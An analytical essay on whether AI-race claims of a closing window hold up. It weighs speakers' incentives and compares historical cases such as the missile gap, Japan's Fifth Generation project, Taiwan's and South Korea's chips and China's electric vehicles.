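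Companies also cite the race to oppose rules that would slow them down. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, calls this "a shield against regulation". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. It carried the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Arbel and Tokson write that the race provides "a convenient alibi" for laboratories that would have neglected safety anyway.

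Companies that agree there is an AI race draw opposite conclusions from it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A government that accepts the premise of a race still has to choose a policy, and companies recommend policies that suit their own interests.

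### What politicians gain

A minister who launches a program gets credit for it immediately, while its faults may not appear until someone else is in office. Spending a year on testing instead leaves the minister with little to show voters. Politicians can also use urgency to blame others, as when Lee accused the previous administration of wasting time. Abiri adds that politicians prefer simple stories, such as that of a race, to complicated truths.

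Two appeals to the European Union in November 2026 show why a stated deadline helps a listener. Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Lovable asked the Union to reserve money for AI in its 2028 to 2034 budget. Twelve days later, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Union's special envoy for industrial AI, said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

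Snabe's window closes between late November 2027 and late May 2028. The budget that LeCun and the others want to change starts in January 2028, so almost all of its money would arrive after the window closes. Either Europe can catch up without most of this money, or it has longer than 18 months. Snabe's plan aims to speed up the use of AI in key industries by 2030, and The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes it as non-binding. He also asked for simpler rules and faster certification. Faster certification would reduce the safety margin if the authorities achieved it by inspecting less.

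### Leaving the race, or choosing a part of it

A commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that *Europe 2031* leaves the European Union only two choices, to compete on American terms or to accept irrelevance. Caudron proposes a third, in which Europe stops racing to build the most powerful model and works over the long term on the most useful applications.

Caudron compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris. The city's transport needs cargo bikes, minibuses and trains, and a faster car would not improve it. He argues that most companies and governments could likewise do their everyday work with last year's models, including open-weight ones. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* supports him on one point, finding that China too is concentrating on spreading AI through its economy and on global influence.

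The comparison works for translating letters or sorting applications, but less well when the outcome also depends on someone else's model. A bank that defends itself with last year's AI may be in trouble if thieves attack it with this year's. Caudron also argues that no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the whole world order. That may be true of the most extreme uses, but the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 without causing such a collapse.

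His plan would not necessarily slow anything down. Europe would still be hurrying to put AI to use, and a missing test would hurt Europeans most directly in hospitals and welfare offices.

Chatham House argues for specializing, one of four strategies it offers middle powers. The others are to align with a superpower, to pool resources with similar countries, and to spread purchases among several suppliers. A country that specializes invests in one or two areas where others cannot do without it. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, the largest company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

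A government could not acquire either position in 18 months. TSMC was founded in 1987, and Chatham House admits that nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. A country can lose such a position quickly, though. Britain had DeepMind until Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss. In that case a window really did close, but Chatham House's remedy is a government body with the power to block such sales, and a country can set one up without deploying any AI system sooner.

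### How much a speaker's interest proves

Suppose a ministry can buy a system for 10 million euros now or for 5 million in a year. If a year's use is worth 8 million to the ministry, it gains 3 million by buying now. If a year's use is worth only 2 million, it loses 3 million. The supplier earns an extra 5 million from the early sale in both cases, so it will probably recommend buying now either way.

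The ministry therefore can't use the recommendation to judge whether hurrying is right. If it thought before the sales meeting that there was a 40% chance that hurrying was right, it should still think so afterward. Suppose instead that an independent engineer recommends hurrying in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. If this engineer says to hurry, the chance that hurrying is right rises from 40% to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%.

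The ministry would also be wrong to lower its estimate just because the supplier wants the sale. Suppliers sometimes know things others don't, such as the length of the queue for chips, and they can offer evidence that doesn't require trusting them. OpenAI cites a study of a Kenyan clinic network in which clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped run that project, so the result deserves a careful check, but it could well be right. Like the World Bank's figures on eye screening, it is evidence that delay does harm, but it doesn't show that a window is closing.

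Many people who urge haste also believe what they say. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that companies that profit from geopolitical conflict may be following their bottom line, but it describes deep conviction in the early writings of Amodei and Altman. *Europe 2031* is also a mixed case. A journalist who worked on it writes in Semafor that the group consisted of technology policy thinkers and investors, and that the other writers consider human extinction a possible result of AI. Investors may profit from a European building boom, but people promoting a product for profit don't usually fear that it could kill everyone.

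Those who favor hurrying can reply that skeptics have incentives too. Researchers who warn about AI need grants, and Caudron writes books, gives talks and advises company boards on strategy. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The skeptics are also less independent of one another than they look, since Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, also co-wrote the research on which Transformer based much of its article.

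Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, goes further. He claims that Chinese propagandists are running a coordinated campaign to convince Americans to stop building data centers, and that lawmakers who call for more regulation are "walking right into it". Kelly's funding doesn't refute his claim, just as Transformer's funding doesn't refute its article. But DeepSeek needed only four months to follow OpenAI, whether or not he is right about the propaganda.

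## Past closing-window claims that proved false

People can check old closing-window claims against what happened, whereas a speaker's motives can't settle whether a window is closing. The five claims below, from the Cold War to the 2020s, were wrong in whole or in part. They show how the mistakes came about, but not how often such claims fail, because other claims not included here were right. In the two military cases, what was at stake was safety from a Soviet attack, and the window was the time left to prepare for one.

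### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 America's bomber force might be almost defenseless against a Soviet missile attack. Their study, usually called the Gaither Report, is available as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). It described the next two years as "critical" and the risk of not acting at once as "unacceptable". A press article in the CIA's files puts the cost of the report's proposals at $19 billion for weapons and $25 billion for civil defense over five years.

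In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate* (1958), Kennedy expected the missile gap to be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964, when the Soviets would have several times as many missiles as the United States. He thought it was too late to prevent the gap, but that the country could still close it by 1964.

These warnings were based on intelligence estimates that later shrank. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the estimates from 1957. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, gives those from 1960, and the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) gives the last one.

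| Estimate made | By | For | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 1960 | 500 |
| Late 1957 | CIA | 1960 | 100 |
| 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| September 1961 | All agencies jointly | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association, so the Air Force's first figure was 250 times too high. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, four months before the Soviets did, and it never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

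Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on Soviet missile deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt that the threat was too serious to leave them out. Analysts also reasoned that the Soviets might have deployed missiles nobody had found. This was sensible until 1961, when satellites had finally photographed most of the country.

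The early figures were also estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians and newspapers compared them with the number the United States planned to build. In January 1960, the Defense Department first gave Congress an estimate of how many the Soviets would probably build.

Self-interest also played a part. The Air Force stood to get more money if the Soviets had more missiles, and its estimates were the highest. The Army and Navy looked at the same evidence and estimated a quarter as many missiles for mid-1961, which was still far too high. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number mattered less than what Americans believed.

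The false claim's effect on the pace of American programs is harder to determine. Bird and Bird report that the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs after the Soviet successes of 1957. But those successes were real and would have alarmed Washington even if nobody had talked of a gap. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, President Kennedy (1961) asked for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of 19 and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. About seven weeks earlier, newspapers had reported that his own defense study found no evidence of a missile gap, as Reeves recalls in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. Kennedy argued for the submarines on the grounds that they could survive a surprise attack, which would be a good reason to build them whether the Soviets had two missiles or 500.

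Despite the hurry, Kennedy also asked in this budget for more practice firings of both missiles to find out how reliable they were.

### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s, American critics of arms control warned of a "window of vulnerability". They expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough by the early 1980s to destroy American ICBMs in their silos, while new American missiles would not arrive until the middle or end of the decade. In a common version of the argument, the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of these ICBMs with as few as 210 of their own 1,400, because each could carry several warheads. The Committee on the Present Danger, which advocated a stronger defense, pressed for an outside review of the CIA's estimates. The review panel, Team B, reported in 1976 that the Soviets were more capable and more aggressive than the CIA had thought.

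The United States responded with a large buildup that included the MX missile. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) describes the Pentagon's plan to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads, so that the Soviets would not know where to aim. Nevada and Utah refused to host it. The Pentagon eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos, even though these were supposed to be too vulnerable.

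*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) checked the claim against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defense industry. Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius within which half its warheads land. American intelligence put this at 220 to 280 meters for the improved missiles the Soviets began testing in 1977. Soviet planners, using their own test results, put it at 350 to 400 meters.

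The difference is larger than it looks. If misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance R of its target is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 meters, and that the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos:

- With a CEP of 250 meters, each warhead has a 63% chance of destroying its silo, and about 140 silos survive.
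- With a CEP of 375 meters, the chance is 36%, and about 410 silos survive.

Real attackers would do worse, because some missiles fail. Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence thought it had a decade earlier. The strongest Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 1,500 pounds per square inch, and about 40 percent could withstand 150 or less. American intelligence had thought they could withstand 5,000 or more.

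Even if Soviet missiles had been accurate, the United States would still have had its submarines and bombers, which could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy's value. People who believed in the window replied that a president would not dare to use them against Soviet cities, because the Soviets would still have missiles to fire at American cities. That reply was a guess about how a president would behave, which archival evidence cannot settle, but it mattered only if the Soviets could destroy the American missile silos.

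Much of the error came from a mistake about timing. American analysts had expected a more accurate generation of Soviet missiles in the early to mid-1980s. When the Soviets tested improved versions of their existing missiles in 1977, the analysts apparently mistook these for the new generation and assumed they were as accurate as forecast. The Soviets did not decide to develop missiles that accurate until 1983, and they deployed them in 1988. Team B had also pushed estimates toward the worst case, and according to von Hippel the CIA's later estimates tended toward it too.

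The claim that U.S. missile silos were vulnerable probably reduced safety. Von Hippel writes that the Pentagon adopted a policy called launch under attack as an "interim" answer to that vulnerability, and that the policy was still in force in 2024. It lets a president fire the missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, which leaves only minutes to find out whether a warning is real. In two false alarms, the crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning instead of the three that the rules allowed, and lost their jobs for it. Von Hippel, who wants to abolish the policy, notes that its main attraction is its low cost, so fear for the silos is not the only reason it survives. Still, the United States gave up some of its time to check warnings because of a danger that the archives show was greatly exaggerated.

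### Japan's Fifth Generation and the programs that answered it

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer, the "Fifth Generation". The machines were meant to reason about what users wanted instead of needing detailed instructions. They would use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, and run on many processors in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

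Other governments feared that Japan would take over the computer industry. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that government delegations left the project's conference believing the project could make Japan the world leader. In response, the European Commission set up its ESPRIT research program and Britain the Alvey Programme. The British government expected Alvey to cost £350 million over five years, with about £200 million coming from the state.

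When a minister announced the Alvey programme to the House of Lords in April 1983, the opposition complained that the government had taken eight months to respond to the report proposing it. Lord Avebury said that at this speed Britain would not stand much of a chance against the Japanese, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. When he asked how much Japan was spending, the minister had no reliable figures beyond those in the report, but was sure that the amount was "fairly substantial". Despite the urgent language, the government had used the eight months to consult industry. It also decided to pay only half the cost of companies' research, because it thought that firms with little of their own money at stake would not take the work seriously.

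DARPA, the U.S. Defense Department's research agency, began its Strategic Computing program in 1983, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised large returns "if we seize the moment" and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It proposed three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage battles at sea. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support in Washington by naming such applications. His colleague Robert Kahn had thought the technology too uncertain for such promises. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA had spent over $1 billion by 1993, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project.

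Japan's project ended in June 1992 without taking over the computer industry. A New York Times article from that month, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reports that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer companies did not want its technology. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The choice of technology had seemed wise in 1982, but by 1992 the industry had gone in another direction. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that people who had once called it reckless now criticized it for failing to reach "such grand goals".

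Some defenders of the FGCS project argue that critics judge it by the wrong measure. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, write that the project was meant to do basic research for the whole world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. Bibel (1992), in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praises it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallel computing. If they are right, the project was less of a failure, but foreign governments were even more mistaken to fear a commercial takeover.

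The Alvey Programme also had mixed results. Georghiou (2018), who helped evaluate it, writes in *To every thing there is a season* that it largely met its technical aims and created a large community of researchers. But few British companies were willing or able to turn the results into products, and leading participants such as GEC and Plessey kept losing ground. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware, which someone compared to a Trabant and the American alternative to a Ferrari. So Britain had good reason to worry about its computer industry, but it misjudged what threatened the industry and what research money alone could do.

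Interested parties helped make the case here too. The information technology industry had asked for the inquiry that led to Alvey. Georghiou repeats an allegation that GEC's chief executive, Arnold Weinstock, personally persuaded Margaret Thatcher to support the program against her instincts.

### High-definition television

Japanese engineers began work on high-definition television in the 1960s, and in the 1980s Japan tried to make its system the world standard. It looked as if whoever set the standard would also sell the television sets. European governments and manufacturers feared a Japanese takeover and backed their own standard, HD-MAC. Both systems sent the picture as an analog signal.

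The New York Times article that Watkins reprints reported in June 1992 that Japan's system was reaching the market just as some engineers expected digital television to make it obsolete. The engineers were right, and Europe gave up on HD-MAC in 1993. US regulators were still comparing proposals in 1990 when a company showed that digital high-definition broadcasting was feasible, and the government adopted a digital standard in 1996.

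Japan and Europe correctly predicted high-definition television but assumed it would be analog. The United States had not planned to wait for digital technology, so its success was partly luck. Waiting also meant that Americans got regular high-definition broadcasts years after Japanese viewers did. But an early mistake in choosing a broadcasting standard is expensive to undo, because millions of households buy equipment that works with it.

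### South Korea's metaverse

In January 2022 South Korea's science ministry published a strategy for leading the industry that builds the metaverse, virtual worlds where people meet as digital characters. The ministry wanted the country to have the fifth-largest share of the world market by 2026. The city of Seoul opened a metaverse platform in January 2023 where residents could get advice and use some city services. It closed the platform in October 2024.

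This is the weakest of the five cases, because the strategy set a target date for success, not a date after which success would be impossible, and the failure of one city's platform does not show how the national industry performed. But it is a good example of a government hurrying when it had little to lose by waiting. People in Seoul could already reach their city government by phone and through its website. If virtual offices had become popular elsewhere, the city could have copied the ones that worked.

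### The errors that recur

Worst-case estimates are useful to military planners, but they mislead when people treat them as forecasts. Combining several pessimistic assumptions can also inflate them quickly. Before the missile gap, American intelligence feared a "bomber gap". Fred Kaplan describes the reasoning in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. Air Force analysts assumed that a Moscow factory worked two shifts, that production would speed up with practice, and that the Soviets would build a second factory. If the extra shift and the extra factory each double output, an analyst who is wrong about both gets four times the true number.

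The analysts also calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit all their presumed targets in America. This made a forecast of about 500 seem reasonable, although the Soviets had never said those were their targets. An estimate of what a rival needs can't confirm an estimate of what it is building if both come from the same guess about its intentions.

Governments also reacted to plans as if they were achievements. In January 1984 a member of the House of Lords said that the launch of Japan's Fifth Generation program had "marked a new epoch in IT", according to Hansard (1984). The project was less than two years old and had eight years to go. A government would make the same mistake today if it counted a rival's announced data centers as though they were running. A better comparison would count what each country has in operation and list its plans separately, with some allowance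 for delays and cancellations.

Another mistake was to treat one technical path as the whole field. A minister in 1982 who called computers and television industries of the future was right, since both became far more important, but that did not make logic programming or analog broadcasting the right way to enter them. DARPA hedged more than Japan did by funding work on chips, computer designs, vision, speech and several other areas. But Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had put the money into networks instead. Nobody in 1983 could have known that networks were the better bet, which is a reason to spread money over several approaches and keep some for later.

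### What a false claim can still pay for

People who defend these programs often say, with some justification, that the money did some good even though the claim was wrong. Bird and Bird credit the alarm of 1957 with new studies in science and engineering and with financial aid for college students. Treleaven thinks the Fifth Generation's greatest effect abroad was to get European companies and universities to do research together, which they had seldom done before. An Alvey project led by the military radio company Racal was an important step toward Vodafone, the mobile phone service Racal launched in 1985. Roland and Shiman (2002) found in *Strategic Computing* that most veterans of DARPA's program believed it had made a historic contribution to computing, though they disagreed about what its goals had been.

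A fair test of this defense would compare the by-products with what the same money could have bought elsewhere, since a billion dollars spent on almost any computer research will train engineers and produce some useful ideas. The New York Times wrote that the Fifth Generation had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, while Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers who worked on it. Both can be true if many others learned from the project without joining it, but the cost per engineer is about $4 million on the lower count and $400,000 if there were a thousand.

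The defense is also stronger for some purchases than for others. Student aid and missile submarines were useful whether or not there was a missile gap. A network of 5,000 shelters would have had little use except against the accurate missiles that the Soviets did not have. A minister who hears a closing-window claim can ask whether the purchase would still be worth making if the date were wrong.

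False claims can also make it harder to raise money later. Georghiou writes that disappointment over Alvey contributed to a second AI "winter" in Britain, a period when interest and funding dried up. The first had followed a damning review of the field in 1973, after which researchers grew so wary of the term "artificial intelligence" that their part of Alvey was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

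## Past windows that were real, and what being early was worth

Some windows did close, and people who want countries to hurry on AI cite them. Winter-Levy (2026) writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, as would China if it had not built its electric vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. South Korea's entry into memory chips is a similar case. These windows were real in the sense that later entrants could not reach the same position, or could only at far greater cost. But Taiwan, South Korea and China each started behind others and took 10 to 20 years to reach that position.

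### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan began building its chip industry before the 1980s, with old technology. In 1973 the government created the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which had 400 employees, ten of them with doctorates, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*. The government then agreed to spend $10 million on a deal with the American company RCA, which licensed its chip technology to ITRI and trained a team of Taiwanese engineers for a year.

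The most advanced computers of the time needed 3-micron chips, which Taiwan could not reliably make. ITRI chose to make 7.5-micron chips for electronic watches, which were easier to produce and still earned a reasonable profit. It opened a demonstration factory in 1977, and within six months 70% of its chips worked, compared with 50% at RCA's own factories. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) recounts that some officials and engineers had opposed the factory because they wanted the state to create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing to companies.

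ITRI turned the factory into a company, UMC, in 1980. ITRI also started a program for more advanced chips, but its president, Morris Chang, saw that these were unlikely to compete with foreign ones. He converted the program into TSMC, which opened in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed.

Later entrants lacked experienced people and nearby suppliers. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* describes the science park beside ITRI, where 449 companies operated at the end of 2010. They included designers, chip makers, testers and suppliers of wafers and equipment, and by one estimate they were 66% more productive than firms outside the park. ITRI wanted 15% of its staff to leave each year and take their knowledge to industry. By the late 1990s, about 40% of the managers in the park's firms had worked at ITRI.

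The window stayed open for at least 13 years, from the 1974 plan for the RCA deal to the opening of TSMC, and persistence mattered more than speed. France's Plan Calcul was already under way when Taiwan founded ITRI, and it aimed to compete directly with IBM in advanced computers. Despite large subsidies, the companies it supported never reached a competitive size, so an early start was not enough.

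### South Korea's memory chips

South Korea assembled chips for foreign companies from the mid-1960s, but was too far behind to develop its own. Samsung announced its entry into memory chips in 1983 and by December had developed a 64K DRAM, then the leading product in DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Asia Business Daily's *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?* reports that this cut the gap with the United States and Japan from over ten years to about four.

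South Korea's government advisers thought the country had no window to enter the chip industry. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, quotes a confidential report from a public research institute, according to which a chip industry required a population of more than 100 million, an income above $10,000 per person, and a home market that bought over half the output. In East Asia, only Japan qualified. A senior official predicted privately that chips would be the first business failure of Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul.

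Samsung became the largest maker of DRAMs in 1992 and of all memory chips in 1993. Its early move from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, was an important step. The larger wafers required 1.4 times the investment and yielded 1.8 times the output, so each unit of output needed 22% less capital. Samsung bought its equipment in a slump, when suppliers gave heavy discounts, and paid only 1.2 times as much as for 6-inch equipment, which raised the saving to a third.

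Speed mattered more in South Korea than in Taiwan, but it was speed in manufacturing. Toshiba had a sample of the 16M DRAM in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and its chip was faster, but Samsung was the first to mass-produce one, in 1991. Samsung could do this because it had kept investing heavily. From 1987 to 1992 it invested about 40% of its chip revenue, while the industry average was about 20%. Samsung and its Korean rivals were also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan in effect set a minimum price for DRAMs, which gave new producers time to recover their early investments.

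The window stayed open for about ten years after Samsung entered. The lead in memory chips had passed from the United States to Japan around 1980 and then to Samsung, but nobody took it from Samsung in the following two decades. From 1993 to 2000 Samsung invested about $1.1 billion a year in DRAMs, 4.7 times the average of the four main Japanese producers. A newcomer would have had to match that spending and learn to start mass production as quickly as Samsung did.

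### China's electric vehicles

China added electric cars to a state research program in 2001, and more than 200 companies took part over the next five years, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Electric Car Industry Gets a Jolt* (2007). In 2009 the government began trials in ten cities. It later set targets of 500,000 electric cars and plug-in hybrids by 2015 and 5 million by 2020, according to Carnegie Endowment (2013).

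China's electric vehicle program started badly. Four years after the trials began, the country had only about 40,000 electric vehicles on its roads, and roughly 80% were public vehicles such as buses (Belfer Center, 2015). Caixin Global's *China’s Government Drove the Electric Vehicle Industry’s Rapid Rise* (2018) reports an estimate that the government spent 393 billion yuan ($56.6 billion) from 2009 to 2017, and that analysts still saw little real consumer demand. *The rise of electric vehicles in China*, by Li, Pham and colleagues, reports that annual production grew from 18,000 in 2013 to 12.89 million in 2024.

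Foreign rivals fell behind mainly in batteries. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that a battery maker's unit cost falls by about 7.5% each time its production experience doubles. A company with 16 times a rival's experience has doubled its experience four more times, so its costs are 27% lower (0.925⁴ = 0.73). Batteries make up 30 to 40% of the cost of an electric car, so this alone would make the car 8 to 11% cheaper to build. From 2016 to 2019 the government subsidized only cars whose batteries came from approved domestic suppliers, which helped those suppliers gain experience sooner. China made more than 75% of the world's electric-car batteries in 2024.

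Even experts missed China's move into electric cars. *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* (Lewin, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 debate in which the business scholar Teece concluded that China's joint ventures with foreign carmakers would not develop electric cars alongside their profitable gasoline models. Meanwhile, China was building a supply chain that covered everything from mining to recycling. Western and Japanese carmakers made only half-hearted attempts at electric cars, and most were content to sell hybrids.

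So the window was open for well over a decade after 2001. It has not shut completely, since the South Korean company LG still had about 11% of the battery market in 2024. The early lead of South Korean and Japanese battery makers did not protect them either, because Chinese companies overtook them.

China gained more from being early to electric cars than most of the companies making them did. It had around 500 electric-car makers in 2018 and about 50 active ones in 2024. The two counts may use different definitions, but Lewin and colleagues also describe hundreds of small manufacturers and brands leaving the market.

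### What happened to the firms that were first

*Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (Urban, Carter and colleagues, 1986) covers 82 consumer brands in 24 product categories. Brands that entered earlier had larger market shares, and the second brand to enter had a share 71% as large as the first's. In studies of PIMS, a large business database, pioneers had an average market share of 29%.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these studies had left out the pioneers that failed. They examined about 500 brands in 50 categories. For 14 of the categories, such as soap and flour, the first seller was too far back in history to identify, so their main results cover 36:

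- 17 fairly recent kinds of consumer goods, such as microwave ovens and light beer.
- 12 categories from a magazine's list of brands that had led their markets in 1923 and had mostly kept the lead for 60 years.
- 7 categories with a famous pioneer, such as copying machines and instant photography.

The second and third groups favored pioneers, so the poor results are more convincing. Golder and Tellis searched books and magazines to find out which company had sold the product first, preferring articles written close to the events. Memory is a poor guide because successful companies get credit for being first. For example, when Xerox launched its office copier in 1959, about 30 manufacturers were already in the business.

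| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Left out | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market when studied | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

Leaving out the failures accounts for about half of the difference in market share. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 failed. The 19 survivors had an average share of 19%, but counting the failures as zeros lowers the average to 10% (19 × 19% ÷ 36). The rest probably comes from companies wrongly labeled as pioneers. In PIMS, companies classified themselves, and 52% said they were among the pioneers.

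The "early leaders" were the companies with the largest market share when sales first began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis suggest that companies consider letting others explore a market first. But their figures for early leaders also have survivorship bias, because a company had to succeed to count as an early leader, so the figures leave out companies that entered just as late and failed. The study is good evidence that entering first doesn't guarantee success, but much weaker evidence that waiting helps.

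That study also measured market share, not profit, so some pioneers may have made good money before they disappeared. Later work fits the view that what a company does matters at least as much as when it starts. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) studied 13 drug brands and found that a late entrant with an innovative product can grow faster than the pioneer. But a lead is still worth defending, because ARF's *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership* describes a study of 125 categories in which brands that lost the lead almost never regained it.

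### Ding's argument that use matters more than invention

Countries can also gain from technologies that other countries invented. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in a 2024 book that this has decided which great powers rose. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarizes his claim that long-run growth comes from spreading such a technology across many sectors rather than from dominating a few leading industries.

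*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many engineers who could apply machines in different trades. Germany made the great discoveries in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. In each case the winner trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, and the gains took decades to appear.

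If this is right, a country that starts using AI a year late loses roughly a year of benefits but can still gain from it in the decades that follow. It would have more reason to hurry to train people than to build a flagship model.

Drezner, one of the reviewers, points out that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Drezner adds that few politicians will plan for a benefit that arrives decades later. Two other reviewers, Wei and Solingen, want a clearer account of which kinds of training work, one that doesn't infer good training from good results. Ding accepts that the book does not specify which kinds work.

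Kang explains Japan's case differently, arguing that it had a much smaller population than the United States and put off economic reforms. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's and its income per person reached about 85% of America's. That answers the point about population, but Japan's failure to reform could still explain much of what followed.

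Wei and Solingen ask whether depending on another country's platforms and standards could create bottlenecks, a question that matters most for non-frontier states. Ding studied great powers, but a smaller country that rents its AI might lose access halfway through those decades. The Taiwanese, Korean and Chinese cases don't contradict Ding, because they concern success in one industry and Ding's theory concerns growth across a whole economy.

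### Eight cases and no success rate

The table sets these three cases beside the five false claims.

| Case | Claimed deadline | True or false | What shut or failed to shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Greatest danger from 1960 to 1964 | False | The Soviet lead did not exist |
| Window of vulnerability | Early to late 1980s | False | Soviet missiles were less accurate than feared |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | No closing date; a ten-year project from 1982 | False | Japan did not take over the computer industry |
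| High-definition television | Before a rival set the world standard | False for analog systems | Digital television replaced them |
| South Korea's metaverse | A target for 2026, no closing date | Unsupported | Seoul closed its platform, and there is no sign that waiting would have cost it anything |
| Taiwan's chips | No known date | Real | Know-how and supplier networks |
| South Korea's memory chips | No known date; official advisers saw no opening | Real | Scale and skill in mass production |
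| China's electric vehicles | Sales targets for 2015 and 2020, no closing date | Mostly real | Battery costs and the supply chain |

Three of these eight closing-window claims were true, but that is weak evidence of how often such claims are true in general. Even with a random sample of eight, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 69%, and these eight were not chosen at random. They are famous, and a case usually becomes famous because it ended in a triumph or an embarrassment.

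Suppose governments claim 100 times that a window is closing, and 10 of the claims are true. If historians write about 8 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones, then 47% of the claims in the history books are true, although only 10% of all the claims were. A historian who prefers fiascos would instead make true claims look rarer than they were.

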